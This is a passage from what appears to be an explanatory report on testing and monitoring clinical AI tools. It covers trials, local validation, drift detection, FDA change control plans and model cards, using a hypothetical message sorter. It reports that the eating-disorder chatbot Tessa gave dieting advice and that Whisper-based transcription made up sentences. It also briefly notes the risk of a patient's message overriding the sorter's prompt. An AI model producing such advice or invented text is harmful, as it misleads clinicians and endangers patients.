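In a prospective study, the product affects the care of real patients and researchers measure what happens to them. In the strongest version, researchers randomly choose who gets the product. No other form of testing can show whether people are better off because of the product. A prospective study is also the slowest and most expensive form, and the only one in which the product's errors can harm patients.

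Two such studies of Penda's tool produced different results. The first, by Korom and colleagues, covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

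The physicians in that study judged written notes, as the academic physicians in Nigeria did. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The effect grew after Penda began coaching clinicians individually, appointing enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and telling clinicians how they ranked at resolving red alerts. A hospital that bought the same software without making this effort shouldn't expect the same benefit.

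In the second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patients' health directly. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had learned from the alerts could apply those lessons to patients seen without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

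Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm.

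The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the groups did not differ in correct antibiotic use, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Together with the Nigerian results, this is good evidence that measuring the quality of notes is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of care.

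The trial's result is weak evidence that the tool is useless. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. By a rough calculation that treats patients as independent, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3%. Detecting a drop to 1.75% would take around 46,000 patients in each group. Epocrates, a medical reference service, similarly reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest gains in such a setting.

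The trial also shows where the benefit may have been lost. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases. A better model could remove some of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, but the larger problem was how clinicians responded to the appropriate ones. None of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial, including six deaths, was linked to the tool.

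Makers can often avoid a very large trial by measuring something that happens more often than treatment failure and is closely tied to the product's purpose. For the sorter, that could be the share of urgent messages that a nurse reads within the hour. Suppose nurses read 85% of urgent messages within the hour without the sorter, and the maker hopes for 90%. A study would need about 680 urgent messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and the hospital receives that many in 17 days. In practice the study would take somewhat longer, because messages read by the same nurse on the same day are not independent. The study would also count it as a failure when a nurse ignores a correct label, which a test of the labels alone can't do.

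### Local validation

Local validation means testing the product where it will be used, on that site's cases and in its workflow. A good trial in Nairobi doesn't show that a product will work in a hospital in Ohio, where patients write differently, staff have different habits, and record systems store information in different places. Hall Render advises organisations that use generative AI in clinical work to plan for local validation, user training and a procedure for escalating problems.

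A model can perform worse where it is used than its developer reported. The best-known example involves a narrow predictive model, not a general AI model. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that used patients' records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but in Michigan the model achieved 63%.

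At the alert threshold that the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. If so, a hospital that switched it on without local testing could not know whether its settings were right.

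Many hospitals that use predictive models don't test them on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a check could be anything from a full study to a brief look at some results. The survey also predates the widespread use of generative AI in hospitals. Tools that write free text are harder to check than tools that produce a score, so the share of hospitals that test them thoroughly could well be lower.

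A local test of the sorter could start with a two-week shadow deployment, in which clinicians label a sample of messages and compare the results with the pass marks. The hospital would then send a few dozen invented messages through the live system, at busy and quiet times, and record how long each one waits before a nurse reads it. This second test takes little effort and can reveal problems outside the model, such as an urgent queue that nobody watches during lunch.

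Some proposals would do part of the check separately for each patient. Paragon Health Institute describes one in which software compares a patient's medical image with the images used to train and test a device before anyone uses the device on that patient. If the image is very different, the physician can choose not to use the device, ask for further checks or give its result less weight. This could help hospitals that see too few unusual patients to test the device on them in advance. It wouldn't detect a poor workflow, and an unfamiliar image only means that the device may be wrong.

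### Small hospitals and shared testing

Even a two-week test requires people who know how to run it. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, the main US hospital lobby, argues that some hospitals, especially rural ones and those that serve poor patients, lack the staff and money for continuing measurement. It says many of them have not adopted AI tools for this reason. Like other hospital groups, the association wants vendors to be responsible for this measurement. It also asks federal agencies to consider providing training, technical help and grants.

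The objection is sound as far as it concerns labour and expertise, but small hospitals also face a statistical problem. A hospital that receives 40 messages a day gets about three urgent ones, so it would take about two months to collect the 181 urgent messages needed to support the 5% limit if the sorter misses four of them.

Hospitals could answer part of the objection by testing together. Ten similar hospitals could collect 181 urgent messages in about six days and share one team of clinicians to label them. The outside organisations that maintain test cases could also run parts of the assessment, under an idea the FDA is considering. Vendors could pay for this work without controlling it.

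But a combined result can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose each of the ten hospitals contributes about 18 urgent messages and the sorter misses four in total, which is within the limit. If all four came from one hospital, the sorter missed about 22% of the urgent messages there, perhaps because many of its patients write in a regional dialect. The team should therefore report results for each hospital as well as the total. Each hospital must also test its own workflow, since neither the vendor nor an outside laboratory can observe whether its nurses read the urgent queue. This test takes an afternoon or two, which even a small hospital can probably manage.

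### Utah's supervised start

An organisation can also begin with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In January 2026 Utah announced an arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system would renew routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state allowed this under a programme that relaxes some rules for limited trials of AI. Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handled that class without them.

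This is a sensible way to start, because it produces evidence about real patients while a doctor is still checking the decisions. It also sets the number of reviews in advance, so the company can't stop as soon as the results look good. But by the rule of three, even if the doctors found no errors in 250 cases of a class, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000. That might be tolerable if the typical error were a needless refusal, which sends the patient to a doctor, but it would be too high for errors such as renewing a drug that interacts dangerously with a new one.

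The value of the 250 reviews also depends on how the doctors do them. A doctor who sees the system's decision first may simply agree with it, as many of the Nigerian health workers did with poor suggestions. Doctors would do better to decide from the patient's information before seeing the system's answer, at least for a random share of cases. And if patients leave a new medicine off the list they give the system, a doctor who reviews the same list will also miss any interaction with it. To find such errors, someone would have to call a sample of patients or check their pharmacy records.

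## Monitoring after launch and handling changes to the model

Once Doctronic's system has passed its 250 reviews in a class of drugs, doctors stop checking every renewal in that class. If the error rate rises a year later because patients have started taking a new medicine or someone has edited a prompt, doctors won't see it in the 250 reviews. Someone has to look for this change in performance over time, called drift, and where to look depends on what has changed.

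### Four sources of change

For the message sorter, the patients, the users, the product maker and the model developer can each cause drift.

| What changes | Example | Signal that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or cases | The hospital takes over a clinic where most patients are over 75 | The subjects and lengths of messages and the writers' ages move away from those in the test set |
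| How people use the product | Patients add "chest pain" to ordinary requests to get a faster reply; nurses open the routine queue later in the day | Sudden growth in a phrase; changes in waiting times and in how often nurses override a label |
| Prompt or documents | Someone shortens the system prompt or uploads a new fever protocol | A log of every edit, and a daily check that the live files match the approved ones |
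| The general model | The developer puts a new version behind the same name | Different answers to a fixed set of messages, although the product maker changed nothing |

No single signal covers all four. If the hospital only tests the model on a fixed set of messages, it won't detect that its patients have become older, and tracking their ages won't reveal that the developer has replaced the model.

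US quality rules for medical devices don't handle some of these changes well. Lenz points out that the rules require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, but a generative AI product can drift without a separate design change. A maker that retested only after design changes would not retest the sorter when the hospital took over the clinic.

The developer's update is the hardest change for the maker to notice. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating the same test every night would be enough to catch unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model. For the sorter, the maker could run the same 1,000 messages every night and record which labels change from the night before. In the earlier comparison, 6 labels changed when the same model ran twice. If 3 to 10 labels change on most nights and 60 change one night, the model or something around it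 is different, even if overall accuracy has hardly moved. The sorter normally handles 1,000 messages a day, so this test would double what the maker pays for the model. Running 200 messages each night and the full set once a week would be cheaper.

### The FDA's three monitoring options

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, summarised by Crowell & Moring, describes three ways to monitor a generative AI device. The maker can repeat the prelaunch tests at intervals and compare the results with the same pass marks. Clinicians can review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or software can track measurements that tend to change when performance gets worse.

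Repeating the tests is a good way to detect changes in the product, because the cases stay the same and any difference in the results must come from the software. But fixed cases don't show how the product performs on new kinds of patients. The maker has to add recent cases from time to time and report the results on them separately, so that the old and new results remain comparable.

Of the three, only clinician review directly measures errors on current patients. Hall Render reports that the FDA has independent clinicians in mind for this role. They should choose outputs to review at random rather than rely on complaints.

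Drift measures are quick and easy to collect, but they are only indirect evidence of how well the sorter works. On an ordinary day, the sorter labels about 260 of 1,000 messages urgent, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 28 up or down. A fall to 200 means something has changed, but only someone who reads the messages can tell whether it was the sorter or, say, the end of the flu season. A steady count doesn't prove the sorter is safe either, because the count would stay the same if the sorter missed ten more urgent messages and raised ten more false alarms.

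### How quickly a weekly review notices a problem

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a tool that drafts 10,000 replies to patients each week. Before launch, 1% of its replies contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose. Each week clinicians read 100 replies chosen at random and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors in 100 replies is

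C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from 100. At an error rate of 1%, the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors are 0.366, 0.370, 0.185 and 0.061. They add up to 0.982, which leaves a 1.8% chance of four or more. The clinicians would therefore get a false alarm about once every 54 weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the error rate rises to 3%, the same four chances add up to only 0.647, so the review has a 35% chance of raising the alarm in any given week. The average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.353, or just under three weeks. During that time the tool makes 200 more serious errors a week than before, or about 570 extra errors in all. The chance that four weekly reviews in a row miss the change is about one in six.

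The hospitals can change the alarm level or the number of replies they review.

| Replies reviewed each week | Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Average time to catch a rise to 3% | Extra serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Every 13 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 340 |
| 100 | 4 | Every 54 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 570 |
| 100 | 5 | Every 5.6 years | 5.5 weeks | 1,100 |
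| 400 | 9 | Every 48 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 240 |

Lowering the alarm level takes no extra work at first, but staff who investigate a false alarm every quarter may stop taking alarms seriously. Reviewing more replies also helps and avoids this problem, but at five minutes per reply, it takes about 33 hours of clinicians' time a week instead of 8.

These calculations assume that clinicians recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 80%, a review of 100 replies with an alarm at four errors takes about four and a half weeks to detect the rise, and the tool makes around 900 extra errors.

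The alarm level also has to suit the error. For the sorter, the dangerous errors are all in the routine queue, which holds about 740 messages a day, including 4 urgent ones if the sorter misses 5% of urgent messages. If the miss rate triples, the queue will contain 12 urgent messages a day, which is still under 2% of the queue. If the hospital checks a weekly sample of 100 routine messages and sets the alarm at four urgent ones, it would take about 13 weeks on average to detect the change, and the sorter would miss some 500 extra urgent messages in the meantime. An alarm at three would detect it in under five weeks on average, with a false alarm only about once a year. The hospital could do better by also checking every patient who visited the emergency department within a day of sending a message that the sorter marked routine.

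Another model could read all 10,000 weekly replies instead of a sample. The FDA asks whether such "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring, and Hall Render notes that the agency recognises someone would have to evaluate these tools too. A supervisor that often misjudges individual replies can still detect a change in the error rate. Suppose it flags 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If 1% of replies are bad, it flags about 377 a week, most of them good. If 3% are bad, it flags about 531. That increase is far too large to be chance, so the hospitals would know within a week that something had changed.

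But the supervisor loses its speed advantage if it rarely detects the new kind of error. A supervisor that detected only 20% of the 200 extra errors would flag about 411 replies, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. The supervisor's developer may also update it, which would change the number of flags even if the product stayed the same. The maker can check for this by having the supervisor grade the same saved replies every week, but the hospitals still need the clinicians' weekly sample.

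### Getting changes approved in advance

Monitoring also helps a maker find what to improve. In the US, however, a device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, when it authorises the device.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but a plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the device's maker must make each change exactly as the plan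 prescribes, and that failing to do so can put the device in breach of US law.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives a full example of intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. This guidance has since been replaced, but Brown and Szewczyk list the example among those in the current version. In the example, the maker's change control plan allows it to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original device's. Retraining reduces false alarms significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the maker updates the labelling and informs users but needs no new submission.

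In another version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to say so on the label. The plan included neither prediction nor a method for testing it, so the maker needs a new submission. This is true however carefully the model was retrained, because a hospital would use a prediction of instability differently from an alarm that a patient is already unstable.

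Comparing each version with the original device matters because small losses can add up. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and each update lowers sensitivity by one point. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, every update would pass, and after five updates the device would have lost five points. If the maker used the original for comparison, the third update would fail because the total loss would be three points.

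Other regulators have begun to agree on what such plans should contain. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), limits changes to those within the product's original intended use. It calls for pass marks that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and a mechanism that keeps a change out of use if it fails them. It also warns that some countries may not accept such plans.

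A plan can allow the same update everywhere or a different one at each site. Local updates may suit each hospital's patients better, but ten hospitals could end up with ten versions, each needing its own monitoring. In the 2024 text, the FDA also asks how the maker will protect test data it reuses for several updates, whether users can opt out of an update, and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version. A hospital should ask the same questions before it signs a contract.

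These plans suit generative AI less well. Hall Render describes a tension between a tool designed for predefined changes and products that may change in ways nobody can fully specify beforehand, for example through a new general model or a rewritten prompt. Innolitics' spokesperson at the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting called the plans "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". Plans for generative AI could work this way, but a plan to adopt the developer's next model if it passes a list of tests doesn't specify what will change in the model. The new model could behave differently in any way the tests don't cover.

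The FDA hasn't decided how to handle changes made after launch. According to Arnold & Porter, it is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. Correcting a spelling mistake on the sorter's help page should need only the note, while replacing its general model should need authorisation. Rewriting the sentence in the prompt that defines "urgent" should be controlled almost as strictly as replacing the model, even though it looks like a small edit.

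### When the model developer makes the change

A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when a change happens. If the developer of a rented model updates it without notice, the new version reaches patients before the maker has tested it. Covington reports that the FDA asks makers which contract terms and technical controls could deal with this.

Version pinning is the simplest technical control. The maker's software requests an exact, dated version of the model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. This stops most silent changes, but the developer can retire the pinned version and may still change the filters or other software around it, so the maker also needs the nightly test. With a downloadable model, the maker can keep its own copy of the weights and decide when to replace it.

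A contract can cover what pinning doesn't. Hall Render suggests reviewing the terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. How much notice the maker needs depends on how long retesting takes. Suppose the sorter's maker needs one week to run the old and new models on the same messages and have nurses read the changed cases, then two weeks for a shadow deployment. If the new model fails, the maker needs another two weeks to rewrite the prompt and three to repeat both tests, for a total of eight weeks. With only 30 days' notice, it would have to switch to the new model before it had finished testing.

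The hospital's contract with the maker should also require written notice of any change to the model, prompt, documents or safeguards, with the test results attached. Otherwise the model developer could tell the maker about a change without the hospital finding out.

Sometimes a developer can't wait eight weeks, for instance because it has to fix a security flaw. The maker and the hospital should agree beforehand on what to do in that case. The sorter could stop labelling messages for a few days while nurses read them in order of arrival, as they did before. This only works if the hospital still has enough nurses.

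### Tessa

Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a rule-based programme for adult women at risk, meaning it followed a script. Its course had eight ten-minute conversations. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, the course reduced at-risk American women's concerns about their weight and shape.

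By 2023, people were using a different version of Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa free of charge, had upgraded its system the year before, adding a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it.

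In spring 2023, NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

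The research on Tessa was no longer evidence about the product, because it concerned a configuration that was no longer in use. NEDA could have discovered this with little effort. A scripted chatbot chooses its replies from a fixed list, so anyone with the list could have asked it fifty questions a week and checked the answers for sentences that weren't on the list. Any new sentence would have proved that someone had changed the software, even if the advice in it was good. Most generative products are harder to monitor because their wording always varies.

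There were also warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it was part of the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, denied that her team had written it. A log linking every reply to a software version would have settled where the wording came from, and NEDA might have learned of the upgrade seven months earlier. Rauws also described a complaint about the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she didn't know which event he meant.

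After Maxwell's report, Thompson said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that", according to the AI Incident Database. If clinicians had read a conversation with each user and found no such advice, the rule of three would put the share of users receiving it below about 0.06%. Without such a review, the number shows only that few people complained. Thompson also said that Cass had noticed unusual activity that might have been an attack, but Maxwell's opening question was one that any visitor might ask.

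Even the scripted version of Tessa had faults. When one user wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa told them to keep recognising their "great qualities". So the trial did not show that the original was safe in every conversation. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* also disputes that it was truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. But if all its replies were prewritten, as Fitzsimmons-Craft said, a specialist could have read every one before launch, which is impossible with a generative model.

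### Whisper-based transcription

Tessa's worst replies were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. But an invented sentence in a medical record can look just like a true one, so the reviewer needs the original recording to check it.

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak or understand language. Most transcripts were accurate, but about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, such as those that added violence to an innocent story. Inventions were more common in recordings with long silences, which put people with aphasia at a disadvantage. The recordings were not medical consultations, and the study tested Whisper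 as it was in 2023, so the 1% is not an error rate for any hospital product.

In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a transcription tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. Schellmann had also worked on *Careless Whisper*. Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. It knew that Whisper could invent text and said it was working on the problem. It told the reporters that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". OpenAI, which developed Whisper, had advised against using it in high-risk settings.

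If the tool invented something in one visit in 1,000, 7 million visits would include 7,000 notes with an invention. Nobody knows the true number or could work it out afterwards without the recordings. Nabla could still have repeated its prelaunch tests on recordings of actors and tracked the length of the notes to detect drift. But a clinician reviewing a sample of notes would have had no recordings of the visits to compare them with.

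Nabla's remaining safeguard was the doctor, who had to edit and approve each note. A doctor would probably notice an invented drug, but an invented line such as "No family history of heart disease" is harder to catch because it sounds like something the patient might have said. The doctor may also be signing the note after ten other appointments.

Deleting recordings protects patients, because a recorded consultation is among the most private data a hospital holds. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that US state laws may further restrict how organisations transfer, use and store such information for monitoring. With patients' consent, though, a maker could keep 100 randomly chosen recordings a week for a month, let clinicians compare them with the notes, and delete the rest at once. It could also run an unrelated speech recognition model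 on each recording, mark any sentence that appears in only one of the two transcripts, and let the doctor listen to those few seconds before the recording is deleted.

### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before launch

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before it reaches the market if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Patients could get useful products sooner, but some would be exposed to errors that a longer test would have found.

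Innolitics argues for the trade because a prelaunch study measures one version of the product on one group of patients, months before anyone uses it, and the company must pay for it before it has any revenue. Monitoring measures the product that patients actually use and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work and has argued for the change since 2024. But the examples of drift above support its point about timing, because even a very large study of the original Tessa could not have detected a later upgrade.

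That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for testing less, because monitoring needs a baseline from the prelaunch tests. In the weekly review of 100 replies, the alarm at four errors works because the hospitals know that the normal error rate is about 1%. If that figure came from a small prelaunch test and the true rate was 2% all along, the alarm would go off about every seven weeks. The hospitals couldn't tell whether the tool was getting worse or had never been as good as they thought.

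Some harms are also too rare or too slow for monitoring to detect. The trial of Penda's tool followed more than 9,000 patients and had a comparison group, yet its results were consistent with anything from a substantial benefit to a small harm. A hospital that only monitors its own results has no comparison group, so if slightly more patients do badly after it installs a product, it may attribute the change to something else, such as a hard winter.

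Monitoring is also difficult because someone has to do it for years. MedTech Dive quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who welcomes the FDA's attention to monitoring because current standards are "still looser than they should be". Owens thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but says from experience that they don't always do so. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is asking how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Until someone answers that question, a promise to monitor gives less assurance than a finished test, because a maker that has already sold the product has less reason to look for problems.

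The FDA's record gives reason to doubt that it will make the trade. Lenz writes on the FDA Law Blog that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after launch to answer remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that in Lenz's experience the agency has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off". Lenz adds that the ideas for control after launch may require new legal powers. But the FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual requirement for authorisation before marketing. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

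A small launch limits the harm done before clinicians catch a problem. How quickly they catch it depends on how many replies they review each week, not on how many the tool writes. If the tool drafts 500 replies a week instead of 10,000, clinicians who review 100 a week will still take just under three weeks on average to catch a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 3%. But the tool will make only about 28 extra serious errors in that time instead of 570. The maker could then expand use in steps, requiring a set number of clean reviews before each one.

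Even so, the trade only makes sense for errors that are common enough to count, that reviewers can recognise, and that someone can correct. A tool that drafts appointment reminders meets all three conditions, since a patient who gets the wrong date can be given the right one. The sorter meets them only in part, because a missed urgent message is hard to find and the delay may already have harmed the patient. Software that starts a clot-dissolving drug on its own fails the most important condition, that errors can be corrected, because the patient could die of bleeding before a weekly review found the error. Its maker therefore has to show before launch that such errors are rare enough.

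## What model cards and other disclosures tell a deployer

A hospital that buys the message sorter didn't run the maker's tests and usually can't inspect the underlying general model, so much of what it knows about the tests and the model comes from the companies' own documents. The best known of these is the model card. Some model cards describe a general model, and others describe a finished product. A card for the general model can't give the sorter's error rate.

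### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They recommended nine fields, shown here with entries that the sorter's maker might write.

| Field | What the developer records | Example for the message sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, type of model, licence | Exact version, and the name of the general model underneath |
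| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | English messages from adult patients; not messages about children |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, first language, subject of message |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the thresholds chosen | Share of urgent messages missed; share of routine messages labelled urgent |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | 1,000 messages kept out of development |
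| Training data | The same details for the training set, where possible | 10,000 messages from two hospitals, 2021 to 2023 |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | 4 of 10 mental health emergencies missed |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and possible harms | A wrong "routine" label can delay emergency care |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests needed | No test of emergencies after surgery |

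The paper's two sample cards covered single-purpose models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for separate groups because an average can hide a failure. When their detector classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The researchers acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it.

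The format suits the sorter well because the sorter also has one job. A general model has thousands of uses, so its developer can't fill in the fields as precisely. OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers adopted the name. These documents have become very long, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, has about 120 pages. Much of a typical system card covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon, whether users can get around its safeguards and whether it deceives people. This helps outsiders judge the dangers of releasing the model, but a hospital choosing a message sorter needs different information.

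### Reading a system card for the message sorter

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is a useful example because it has a section on health, though newer models have since replaced GPT-5. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on HealthBench, its own set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rules written by 262 physicians. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 46.2%, compared with 31.6% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

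If the sorter ran on GPT-5, its maker could use the card as follows.

| Question about the sorter | What the system card offers | What the maker still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | Broad categories, such as public web pages, data from partners and material from users and trainers | Whether the training data included the maker's test cases or outdated medical guidance |
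| Can it recognise an emergency? | HealthBench scores, and a large drop in errors in potentially urgent situations compared with older models | The share of urgent messages it misses with the sorter's prompt and one-word labels |
| Can a patient's message override the prompt? | Tests of whether the model keeps to the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Whether "label this message urgent" changes the label |
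| Is this use acceptable? | A statement that the models don't replace a medical professional and are not for diagnosis or treatment | Whether sorting messages for a nurse falls within the developer's terms |
| When will the model change? | Nothing the maker could plan around | Notice periods and retirement dates, from the contract or the developer's service pages |
| Do nurses act on the labels? | Nothing | The results of a trial with nurses |

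HealthBench scores are shares of the available rubric points, so 46.2% doesn't mean that more than half of the replies were dangerous. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which would not meet the FDA's suggested standard of independence from the model developer. HealthBench also grades full replies, while the sorter produces one word, and the retest of the ChatGPT Health scenarios showed that the answer format can make a large difference to results.

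OpenAI could not have supplied most of the missing answers, since it had never seen the sorter's prompt or the hospital's messages. But it controls when its models change. A product maker can reasonably expect a developer to list or link to update notices and retirement dates in the card.

### Cards for the finished product

The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems, technology companies and universities, publishes the Applied Model Card, a template for describing AI products used in healthcare. The product's maker lists the intended workflow, target patients, uses to avoid, known risks and any foundation model inside the product. The maker also reports results on usefulness, fairness and safety, and for each result explains what the measure was for, describes the test data and justifies the method.

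A good safety entry for the sorter would be "missed 4 of 80 urgent messages (5%); the true rate could be as high as 11%; tested in March on messages from one hospital". "95% sensitive" could describe the same test but would omit the sample size, date and site. The coalition's template has room for all of these details, but a maker can still leave them out.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card for a device and an example of the public summary that accompanies a 510(k) clearance, with a card attached. A card published in such a summary has an advantage over one on a company's website, because FDA reviewers can compare it with the evidence in the maker's submission.

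The submission would contain much more than the card. According to Innolitics, the draft proposes that makers describe each model's inputs, outputs, architecture, training method, thresholds and calibration, any pre-trained models, and the processing before and after the model runs. A hospital normally sees only the parts of this that the maker includes in the summary or the labelling. The FDA still labelled the document a draft in July 2026, so the example card is not required.

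Another US health agency required product-level disclosure for some tools. Under a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, companies that sell certified health record software must give users information, called "source attributes", about the decision-support tools they supply. For tools that learn from data, the rule lists 31 attributes in nine groups, including the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, steps taken to make it fair, measured performance and the update schedule.

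The rule has two large gaps. First, a record company has to provide the attributes only if it supplies the sorter as part of its certified software. If the hospital buys the sorter from a separate company, the record software only has to include a place to enter them, and nobody has to fill it in. Second, a record company may mark the results of external validation as unavailable. That is honest, but it leaves the hospital without the most important evidence, the kind that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model.

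In December 2025 the agency proposed a deregulatory package called HTI-5, which would remove the source attributes, described by the agency as model card requirements. A proposal has no effect until the agency issues a final rule, so a hospital should check the current text before citing the requirement in a contract. It can also guard against a repeal by writing the fields it needs into the contract.

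### How much information is missing

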